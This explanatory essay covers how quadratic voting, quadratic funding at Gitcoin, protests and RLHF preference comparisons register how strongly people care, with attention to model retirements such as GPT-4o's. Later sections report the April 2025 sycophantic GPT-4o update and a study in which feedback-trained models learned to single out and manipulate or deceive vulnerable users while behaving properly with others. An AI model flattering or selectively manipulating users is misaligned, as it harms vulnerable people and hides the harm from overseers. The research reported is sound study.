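Under quadratic voting, the price of an extra vote rises only within a single account. Dana would pay $10,000 to cast 100 votes from her own account. If she spread them over 100 accounts, each would cast one vote for $1 and she would pay $100. In general, V votes cost V² from one account, but spread evenly over k accounts they cost:

k × (V / k)² = V² / k

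Cheaper votes also give her a reason to buy more. Her best strategy is to buy as many votes with each account as she would with only one, so k accounts give her k times the influence. Voice credits have the same weakness, because each account has its own budget. With 100 credits per account, someone with 20 accounts can put 200 votes on a question instead of 10.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates what such attacks would cost in organizations run by votes of crypto token holders. Splitting a holding gains nothing when votes are proportional to tokens. But if votes rise with the square root of the holding, an attacker could match the honest voters of the crypto exchange Uniswap with $74,900 spread over many wallets, about a four-thousandth of the cost under proportional voting. The same money in one wallet would buy 0.38% of the votes needed. The estimates assume that honest voters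 wouldn't respond to the attack, but they could be far off and splitting would still make the attack much cheaper.

Fake votes are a problem under simpler rules too. Public AI leaderboards rank models by asking visitors to choose between two answers from unnamed models. Hiding the names gives limited protection, because an attacker can often recognize a model from its style. Rui Min and colleagues (2025) used past votes from one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, to show that a few hundred rigged votes could move a chosen model up the ranking. Their experiment does not show how often this has happened.

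### How many people it takes

Real people can pool their votes in the same way. In the earlier example, 90 users would each gain $100 from retiring a model and 10 would each lose $500. If the 10 act alone, each buys two and a half votes and they lose by 45 to 25, which is the correct result because the majority has more at stake in total ($9,000 against $5,000). If the 10 agree to buy five votes each, they win by 50 to 45, and each pays $25 to avoid a loss of $500.

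Each member of the ring is tempted to break the agreement, because a member who bought only two and a half votes would save $18.75 and the ring would still win by 47.5 to 45. If three members did this, the ring would lose.

Weyl estimated how many people would have to collude to do serious damage in an electorate the size of California's. He assumed the worst case, in which the colluders are the people with the most at stake on one side.

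| Situation | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody expects a ring, and its members keep their agreement | 3–7 people |
| Nobody expects a ring, but its members can break their agreement | Nearly 100 people |
| Other voters expect a ring | About 1,000 people |
| One person has fake accounts that nobody expects | 12–24 accounts |
| One person has fake accounts that others expect | Hundreds of thousands of accounts |

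The first figure is hardly better than that for the pivot mechanism, which two people can defeat. More colluders are needed when other voters expect a ring, because those voters then think a close result is more likely and buy more votes. Weyl was at least 90% confident in the heuristic claims behind these numbers. The number needed also depends on how unequal people's stakes are. If stakes have an upper limit, two people may be enough when nobody expects them to collude.

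Users who are attached to the same AI model already meet in online forums, where a thousand of them could agree on a plan in an afternoon. Weyl finds it reassuring that the authorities would probably notice a colluding group of 100 or 1,000 people, but a company could easily discover such a plan and still have no good reason to forbid it.

With voice credits, users who care about only one question already spend their whole budget on it, so they can't agree to buy more votes, but they can still trade votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each care about a different project. Suppose each has 100 credits. If they act separately, each casts 10 votes for their own project. If both spend 50 credits on each project, each voter casts 7.07 votes per project, and both projects get 14.14 votes. Each voter gains a factor of √2 without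 using fake accounts. With ten people and ten questions, the factor is √10, or about 3.2.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting, with or without a budget. Vote trading also distorts the information about how strongly people care, which is what makes voice credits attractive to a company. If two voters who each care about only one project agree to split their credits evenly between both projects, their ballots suggest that each cares equally about both.

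### What happened at Gitcoin

The longest practical experience of these problems comes from quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People donate to projects, and a sponsor adds enough to bring each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. It also gets $10,000 if one person gives $1 from each of 100 accounts.

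Two project owners can also fund each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines the incentives. If each has $100 and gives half to their own project and half to the other's, both projects receive $200. If one doesn't return the favor, the other has spent $100 but their project receives only $50. In a single round, each would be tempted to cheat. When the same projects return round after round, the threat of losing a partner can keep the arrangement going.

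Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has run many such rounds. In its fourteenth round, in 2022, it flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors as fake accounts and excluded them from the matching calculation, according to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*. But Gitcoin estimated that only about 9,900 accounts were fake. If so, it wrongly excluded at least 6,100 donors, more than one in six of the honest ones. It attributed the errors partly to checking only 3,000 accounts by hand, down from 12,000 in the previous round. Many owners of fake accounts hoped that projects would later reward donors with free tokens, and weren't trying to influence the matching.

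Gitcoin also had trouble with real donors. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds, and six complained that the formula favored the most popular projects. Several called it a "popularity contest". The paper also gives a theoretical reason. Quadratic funding produces the best total result if donors care only about their own benefit. When they also donate for the sake of friends or fellow community members, the formula counts some benefits more than once and gives those projects too much.

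Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that sorts donors into groups and adds matching money only when people from different groups support the same project. Suppose four people each give $1 to a project. The original formula adds $12 in matching money, before any scaling to fit the sponsor's budget. If the four form two separate groups of two, the new formula adds $4. If they all belong to the same group and no other, it adds nothing. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported.

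Round managers used the new formula, alone or mixed with the old one, in 32 of the next 38 rounds. The formula also made fake accounts much less profitable. In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, Joel_m and umarkhaneth simulated attacks on a round with about 4,000 donors, in which each project's ten largest donors split their donations among up to 100 accounts each. In the worst case, a project's share of the matching money rose by 0.2 percentage points.

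Honest donors also lost out. One manager told Miller and colleagues that people who had watched projects for years and independently reached the same conclusion "start getting penalized". In the discussion below Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a participant asked why a project with 79 donors received $356 in matching money while one with 41 donors and a third of the donations received $5,298. Gitcoin's staff told other projects with the same complaint that the formula favors donors from a range of communities, and suggested they encourage their supporters to donate elsewhere too.

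### What the defenses cost honest minorities

No formula can solve the problem of fake accounts using only the ballots. Joel_m and umarkhaneth give a simple argument for quadratic funding. Suppose nobody can ever gain by splitting a donation between accounts. The formula must then treat Alice and Bob as one person donating from two accounts. By the same reasoning, it must treat all donors as one person, and a single donor attracts no matching money. Voting has the same difficulty. If 100 accounts count for more than one account with the same total budget, someone has a reason to create 100 accounts. If they count for the same, the number of real people no longer matters. A company therefore needs some evidence about who is behind each account.

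Checking identities is the most direct defense, but people differ in how willing they are to show a passport to a company that stores their intimate conversations. Someone who relies on a chatbot during a mental health crisis may care a great deal about a model and still refuse. Gitcoin's brief gives an example of 100 accounts, 20 of them fake, in which strict checks leave only 20 with a full vote and 20 with a partial one. If the company instead lets everyone in and removes suspicious accounts afterward, it might remove 15, two of them by mistake, and miss seven fakes. Gitcoin preferred the second approach, although its own record shows that the number of mistakes can be far higher.

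Automated checks have a similar bias. Gitcoin later scored donors by the past activity of their crypto wallets, and acknowledged that the model sometimes flagged new users by mistake. In a reply to Joel_m and umarkhaneth, an organizer trying to bring in a community with little history on Ethereum asked whether its members' donations would attract any matching money. A staff member agreed that this was a gap.

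Charging for accounts makes fakes more expensive, but the protection grows slowly. Suppose an attacker buys votes at the quadratic price and each account costs c dollars. The attacker gets the most votes per dollar by spending c on votes from each account as well, which buys √c votes for 2c dollars:

votes per dollar = √c / 2c = 1 / (2√c)

If accounts cost $20 each, an attacker with $10,000 can get about 1,118 votes by using 250 accounts, compared with 100 votes from one account. Raising the account price to $80 only halves the attacker's votes. A company could avoid charging people specifically to vote by limiting voting to existing subscribers, but free users would then have no say.

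Discounting similar votes is the most dangerous defence for minorities, because people who share an intense preference will vote alike even when they haven't colluded. Suppose 1,000 devoted users each put 10 votes on keeping a model, and the company counts any group of m similar voters as √m people. The 1,000 users then count as about 31.6 people, and their 10,000 votes as about 316.

Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a project called Crypto Babes Club, which had 207 donors. Their wallets were created around the same time, gave similar amounts and supported nothing else. Gitcoin treated this as an attack, but added that even real donors of this kind would have been "misaligned with the larger community". That objection may be sensible when a sponsor wants to fund projects with broad appeal. In a vote on whether to keep a model for a small group, the same objection would decide the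 matter against the group in advance.

A batch of wallets created together suggests that one person controls them, but support for only one project doesn't, because honest enthusiasts behave that way too. An AI company should look for evidence of common control, such as a shared payment card or identical activity, and ignore similarities in how people vote. It could also accept only accounts that were active before it announced the vote. This would stop people from creating accounts for the vote, but it would also exclude newcomers and anyone who had already left because of an earlier change.

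### What a protest tells a company

Users can show that they care without voting. The political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled protest as a source of information in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). In her model, people know different things about how a policy affects them, and taking action requires some sacrifice. Extremists protest and apathetic people stay at home regardless of what they know, while people in between protest only if what they know makes it worthwhile. A political leader who understands this subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes the policy only if enough other people have protested.

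Suppose a company knows that about 5,000 people object to every model retirement. It learns almost nothing if 5,000 people protest against the next one. But if 20,000 protest, about 15,000 of them don't usually object, and the company has reason to think this retirement is worse than it expected.

This discount is reasonable on average but unfair to some people. Lohmann notes that extremists' information can fail to reach others, because nobody can tell when they have a particularly good reason to protest. The protests of August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, were informative partly because the company hadn't expected them. In February 2026, the same people may have had more to lose, since OpenAI was removing the model for good, but the company knew the campaign well by then and another protest would have been less surprising.

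Lohmann's model is mainly about information, such as whether a policy works badly. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) applies a similar idea to preference intensity, which voters demonstrate by doing something burdensome, as they would in an ordeal. A petition signature takes a few seconds, so 20,000 signatures show that 20,000 people, if they are all real, care enough to spend at least that long. An hour spent writing to the company is better evidence, but people also campaign because they enjoy being with other campaigners or think it is right.

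Silence is even harder to interpret. If retiring a model benefits each of a hundred million people by one cent, none of them will march in favor of it, although together they gain $1 million. A company that saw only the protests against retirement would overlook that gain. Protest can also make decisions worse. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (1994), Lohmann finds that protests before a vote sometimes add noise to what the vote alone would have revealed.

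### The #keep4o posts

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest of August 2025 using 1,482 public English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. The posts used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one account wrote 79. More than half of the accounts posted only once.

Two researchers read every post and classified about 13% as expressing instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model as a tool, and about 27% as expressing relational attachment, with 6.3% expressing both. One user called the model a partner in a creative business, and another wrote about losing a digital friend.

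Most of the 13% appears to come from a code for posts about feeling respected, validated or understood. Only 3.7% of posts received the code for productivity and automation, so the 13% is not the share of people who needed GPT-4o for work. Both percentages are shares of posts, so an account that posted 79 times could count 79 times.

Lai then used software to search the posts for words associated with loss of choice and with rights, to see whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to make claims about rights. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", 51.6% made a rights-based claim. The rate was 14.9% among the 1,410 posts that mentioned loss of choice only indirectly or not at all, and 14.6% among the 41 posts in between.

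The 51.6% represents 16 posts. Even if each came from a different person, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 68%. Lai treats the jump as suggestive. The word lists may also have created some of the association. Lai describes them as mutually exclusive, but the published examples count "removed without consent" as coercive language and "consent" as rights language, so a single phrase could put a post in both categories. The result still fits the comments Lai quotes from paying customers, who objected to losing the ability to choose as well as the model.

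These posts are good evidence of why some people were upset. They show that GPT-4o mattered to them in different ways, including some that a usage share or a test of answer quality would not measure. A company could use the posts to decide what to ask in a proper survey.

The posts can't show how many users felt this way, because everyone in the sample had chosen to use a campaign hashtag. They also can't show how much any of these users would lose, because calling the model "my everything" takes no more effort than mild praise, and people write differently for an audience. Users who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to post under #keep4o, so the sample can't be used to compare their feelings with those of the campaigners. Lai acknowledges most of these limits.

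Surveys that campaigners run among themselves have the same problem, but worse. If 95% of the people who answer a survey in a forum for GPT-4o's admirers say that losing it would devastate them, the figure describes only people who joined the forum, saw the survey and wanted to answer it. Collecting 5,000 answers instead of 500 would make the percentage more precise but no more representative. A company could learn more from 500 answers if it invited a random sample of the model's users and most of them replied.

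### Organizing without deception

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* calls collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding because deterring it conflicts with building communities. People who share an interest naturally talk to one another, recruit others and agree on what to ask for. If a company treated all coordination as manipulation, it would hear only from isolated individuals, who are the least likely to know that a decision is coming.

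Fake accounts misrepresent how many people want something. If a group agrees that everyone will claim to need $5,000 to give up a model, when most would accept $50, they misrepresent how much they want it. Paying people to vote misrepresents both. Gitcoin prohibits rewards for donating to a particular project, and in 2025 it removed two projects from matching for offering such rewards.

A campaign that tells users about a product's retirement, explains why it matters and asks them to vote doesn't misrepresent anything, even if it changes the result. It may bring out people whose strong preferences the company would otherwise have missed. If the other side has no campaign, the company can check the turnout against a random sample, as with any open ballot, and doesn't need to disqualify anyone.

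Vote trading is a less clear case. Dana and Viktor's ballots would misrepresent their priorities, yet legislators make such bargains openly. One useful test is whether an activity would still work if everybody knew about it. A petition would, but fake accounts wouldn't, because the company would delete them. A trade between two groups might still work. A company that wants to use ballots to learn what each person cares about should say beforehand whether it allows such trades.

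## Strength of preference in the feedback that shapes AI behaviour

Developers shape how a chatbot behaves by showing people pairs of answers, asking which one is better, and training the model to produce more of what people pick. Each pick works much like a vote, in that it records which answer the person prefers but not how strongly.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeller, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these picks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

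To turn picks into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a labeler picks A is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses, A and B, have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a labeler picks A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training finds the scores that make the recorded picks most likely. If 73% of labelers pick A, A scores one point more than B. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, so the gap is one point whether the 73% find A slightly nicer or badly need it.

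Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what these scores measure when people really do disagree. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer its own score. The scores then rank answers by Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against a rival drawn at random. The proof looks at what happens when the developer raises r(A) slightly. The training error changes in proportion to A's predicted win rate minus its actual one, so at the best fit the two must be equal:

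actual win rate of A = average over rivals Z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(Z))))

The right-hand side rises with r(A), so an answer that wins more often always has a higher score.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the developer compares every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, even though most labelers prefer A to B.

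That may be the right result, since B is a sensible compromise if the 40% detest A and the 60% hardly distinguish it from B. But the labelers would make the same picks if the 60% cared a great deal about getting A. The Borda score estimates how much someone prefers one answer to another by counting the answers they rank between the two, and that count depends on which answers the developer tests. Language models often produce one answer in several wordings. If the developer adds three rewordings of A, and people choose among the versions of A at random, each version wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so A comes first although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

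Many developers discard even more information by replacing the picks on each pair with the majority's choice before training. A then comes first because it beats both rivals, and the 40% have no effect.

### The same win rate from different populations

A win rate is a single number that combines how many people prefer an answer with how strongly they prefer it. In the table, 100 people choose between A and B with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using each person's strength of preference as the difference between the two answers' scores.

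| Population | How often each group picks A | A's overall win rate | Total gain from choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50 prefer A by 4 units, 50 prefer B by 4 | 98% and 2% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 prefer A by 8 units, 90 prefer B by 0.22 | 99.97% and 44% | 50% | About 60 |

In the first two populations, A and B produce the same utilitarian sum, so a developer who cared only about the sum could choose either. A developer who also cared about the worst individual losses would want to know which population it had, because in the second, either answer badly disappoints 50 people, and a third answer that everyone finds acceptable might be better.

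In the third population, A is worth 80 units in total to ten people and B is worth about 20 in total to everyone else, yet the comparisons show a tie. The ten already pick A 99.97% of the time, so their picks would barely change if they cared ten times as much.

### How much a developer can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how serious this loss of information can be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable utilitarian sum and the sum a method achieves with the limited information it has. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what was possible. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. Someone who values A at u(A) and B at u(B) picks A with probability:

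1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The number β describes how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. Someone with the strongest possible preference for an answer picks that answer 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99.3% if β is 5.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

That comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. Collecting more people's comparisons doesn't help. More reliable choices make the problem worse because hesitation reveals that a preference is mild. If everybody always picked their favorite, mild and strong preferences would produce identical data.

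The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. For example, if β = 5, answer A might be worth 1 to each user in a 2.5% minority and 0 to everyone else, while every other answer is worth 0 to the minority and 0.01 to each of the remaining users. Each minority member then has 100 times as much at stake as each of the others, well above the break-even ratio of about 39, so A's total value is about 2.5 times that of any other answer. But every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 answers to choose from can only guess which one has the highest total value.

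The next table gives approximate bounds for large β. Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons.

| Method | Distortion if the model can give any answer | Distortion if it must stay close to its earlier behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
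| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

Nash learning therefore achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse partly because its scores depend on which answers the developer compares most often. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while three users in 10,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose also that C appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the few users who value it nearly always choose it, so RLHF scores B above A. If the model has to stay close to its earlier behavior and so can hardly ever give C, RLHF trains it to give B, although users value A over 300 times as much on average.

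The minority has far too much influence in that case, but too little in the previous one. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly RLHF can do if the developer compares answers in the same proportions as the model produces them, so the exponential result is a warning about unbalanced data, not an estimate for a typical chatbot. They point out that Chatbot Arena uses the same formula to rank models and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The model at the top of such a leaderboard could be much less useful on average than one below it.

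### A second question for each person

Asking people twice can distinguish the first two populations in the earlier table. Suppose everyone chooses between A and B, then chooses again without remembering the first choice. If all 100 are indifferent, about half will switch. If 50 strongly prefer A and the other 50 strongly prefer B, only about 3.5% will switch.

People remember their earlier answers, so a developer who wants a second comparison from someone would have to ask about a different pair. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied what a second comparison can reveal. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and each person by the weight they give each feature. Suppose half of users want warm answers and half want cool ones. With one comparison per person, every pair of answers splits 50–50. The same would happen if users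 disagreed about length instead, so the developer can't tell which they disagree about. With two comparisons, the developer can see that people who pick the warmer answer once tend to do so again. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough people and a rich enough choice of pairs. A single comparison is enough if people also report whether their preference is strong.

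The developer has to know which picks came from the same person, and many datasets don't record that. A company whose users have accounts could easily record it.

Ge and colleagues also found that one comparison per person is enough to identify the answer with the highest utilitarian sum, which seems to contradict the distortion bound. Their result depends on scaling each person's weights to the same overall magnitude. Like an equal budget of voice credits, this assumes that everyone has the same total stake. A second question can therefore show what people disagree about under this method, but not who has more at stake.

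### Asking labelers for amounts

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for a better answer. They did so because of an impossibility proof that applies even when there is only one person to satisfy. Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model 2 has a slightly better style on another. One developer cares more about the medical error and a second cares more about style, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any training method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both developers, even though it is the wrong choice for one of them.

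Five labelers, a mix of students and freelancers, provided more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay labels for pairs of answers. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. In one pair that received a high value, the worse answer to a question about data structures was nothing but a spreadsheet error. In a pair with a low value, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal. Training then used these amounts directly, choosing scores to make the following squared error as small as possible:

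(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − stated amount)²

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge which they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, training on amounts selected a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for training on ordinary comparisons. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the success rates were 91.67% and 33.33%, respectively.

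The second experiment used simulated preferences, and training on amounts produced an average score 50% higher. In the third, Whitfill and Slocum trained a small language model on their own labels. The model gave the preferred answer about equally often with either method (51.6% against 51.1%). When they weighted each case by the stated amount, training on amounts did better (56.7% against 52.8%). The model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, which suggests that it gave up small improvements to get important cases right. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, that model won 5.9% of comparisons and the other won 3.80%. Both lost nearly all the time, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for the difference. The first experiment is the stronger evidence because it checked the choice of model against what labelers wanted.

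The payments were hypothetical, which usually makes stated amounts too high. Labelers also judged answers to other people's questions. Someone earning $15 an hour to assess an answer about chest pain may value it very differently from someone who has chest pain.

Whitfill and Slocum also rescale every labeler's answers to have the same variance. If Dana would pay ten times as much as Viktor for every improvement, their answers become identical after rescaling. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to learn a single developer's preferences by using labelers to measure them. But it would remove the information a company needs to find out which of its users have the most at stake.

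### Labelers who misreport

Paid labelers usually have little reason to lie about which answer they prefer, but users who want a particular kind of chatbot have a reason once they know that the company trains on their feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) modeled labelers who want the finished model to suit their own tastes and can misreport those tastes. They found that, under a training method designed to maximize total benefit, one dishonest labeler could make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, and this shifts the model away from what all the others want.

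A strategyproof method would remove the temptation to misreport preferences, but with k labelers it can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value to them, or 1% if there are 100 labelers. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the method must either follow one labeler or always choose between the same two answers. If it follows one labeler whose favorite answer is worthless to the other 99, it may pass over an answer that is worth nearly as much to each of the 100.

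Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. The developer estimates how much weight each labeler gives a feature, such as warmth, and uses the middle value. If five labelers have weights of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2. If the labeler with a weight of 4 pretends that it is 100, the median is still 2, while the average rises from 2.4 to 21.6. Labelers therefore gain little by lying, provided that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior separately. But the median would also be 2 if the weight of 100 were genuine.

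*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategyproof rule with the same drawback. People vote separately on each decision the model will face, and the rule counts only which side they are on, not how strongly they feel.

### Protecting groups by their size

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, both RLHF and Nash learning can produce a model that gives the first answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called population-proportional alignment, which gives each answer roughly in proportion to its share of supporters.

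Comparisons between pairs set an upper limit on how many people like each answer best, though they don't show the exact number. If A wins only 60% of its comparisons with some rival, at most 60% of people can have A as their favorite. The method finds each answer's lowest win rate against any rival, and the model gives answers in proportion to those rates. In the earlier example with three answers, the lowest rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches people's first choices exactly.

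Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time but never included some groups' favorites. Under the proportional method, every group's favorite appeared at least 49% as often as the group's size would warrant, and recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time. Groups also had much less to gain by misreporting their preferences under a version that slightly favored popular films than under RLHF. In tests on a small language model, proportionality improved by slight to substantial amounts, but another AI model sorted the answers into groups and probably made mistakes.

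Like drawing one ballot at random, the method protects minorities in proportion to their size, regardless of how strongly they feel. This variety is useful for recommending films or suggesting story plots, but it hardly helps someone with a language impairment who needs short, plain sentences. If only 0.1% of users want such sentences, that person would get them in about one reply out of a thousand.

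### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

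Automated tests before the release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

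The testers were reporting a possible defect rather than a personal preference, so their concerns should not be counted as minority votes. One accurate report of a defect can matter more than thousands of favorable ratings. Ratings also record how an answer feels at the time, so someone whom the model praises for a reckless plan may click thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later. OpenAI said that in future it would block a release over concerns like the testers', even if trials with users went well.

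In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

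An average rating would hide manipulation of a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose manipulation raises approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 90% and has no effect on other people. Overall approval rises from 50% to 50.8%, and the company sees a small improvement. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was much easier to detect because the model flattered users in general, and many of them complained within days.

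### Small shares in acute distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Altman reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure.

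Suppose a more flattering default gave each of the 800 million users a cent's worth of extra pleasure, or $8 million in total. If it also seriously harmed one in a thousand of the people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1,200 people. The harm would outweigh the pleasure if it averaged more than $6,667 per person, and any reasonable estimate of the harm from a suicide attempt is far higher.

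OpenAI's figures count people who showed signs of distress, many of whom would have been in distress even without ChatGPT. Talking to it may have helped some of them. A company comparing two versions of a model would need to know how each affected these people, which thumbs-up ratings don't measure. It would also need a large trial, because in a random group of 10,000 weekly users, only about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania, too few to detect even a doubling of harm with much confidence.

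### When each user can have a different answer

A company doesn't have to settle every disagreement between users. If Dana wants warm answers and Viktor wants brisk ones, a setting can satisfy both without anyone having to find out who cares more. In its first notice about the sycophantic update, OpenAI said that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and that it planned to offer a choice of personalities.

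Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much it can help to give different types of user different answers. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two answers, and each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same mix of answers, produces an average value of 0.5. Giving each type the answer it values raises the average to 1.

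The method learns from one comparison per person and sorts users into groups, which may overlap, based on what the company already knows about them, such as their settings. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the benefit that the best single mix for its members would have provided (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% (1.28) when everyone faced the same mix. If a group's members share a favorite, the method comes close to perfect for them, even without measuring how strongly they feel. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, it does no better in the worst case than treating everyone alike.

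Personal settings work best when they are easy to provide and affect only the person who chooses them. Developers can't use them to decide how far a model should help with hacking or fraud, because the people at risk aren't the ones choosing. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested their methods on preferences about kidney allocation and the distribution of donated food, where giving something to one person means another goes without.

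A company has to choose one default for all its users. Few people change defaults, as the jump in the use of reasoning models in August 2025 showed. Users who would change a bad default lose only a few seconds, so the choice matters most for those who wouldn't. The company knows little about what these people want, and some of them may be too unwell to look for a safer setting.

People also won't necessarily use a setting well. A user experiencing a delusion might choose the most agreeable personality available. Halpern and colleagues note that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and that some researchers want to limit it for this reason. Any limit applies to everyone, so the company still has to weigh some people's interests against others'.

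Wojtowicz and colleagues work out how to maximize total utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Suppose one safety rule produces a net benefit of 1,000 units but leaves each member of a small group 60 units worse off, while another produces a net benefit of 800 and nobody loses more than 20. A developer who allows nobody to lose more than 50 would choose the second. The limit protects people with a lot at stake, however few they are. But applying it requires knowing how much each person would gain or lose, which ordinary comparisons don't record, and anyone who knows the limit has a reason to claim a loss just above it.

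## Which AI models to keep available

A setting that gives some users warm answers and others brisk ones costs a company almost nothing. Keeping an old model available costs more, because it needs its own computers, safety tests and staff who still know how it works. The company therefore has to compare what the model's users would lose if it were retired with what everyone else would gain.

According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly linearly with the number of models. Each additional model therefore adds about the same cost. A company that released five models a year and retired none would be serving 25 after five years, at about five times the cost of serving the first five, although most people would use only the newest few.

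### Comparing losses with costs

Suppose n users would each lose an average of a dollars' worth a month if the company retired a model. Staff, testing and security for the model cost F dollars a month. It also needs m more machines than the same users would need on a newer model, and each machine is worth h dollars a month in its best alternative use. Keeping the model is worthwhile if:

n × a > F + m × h

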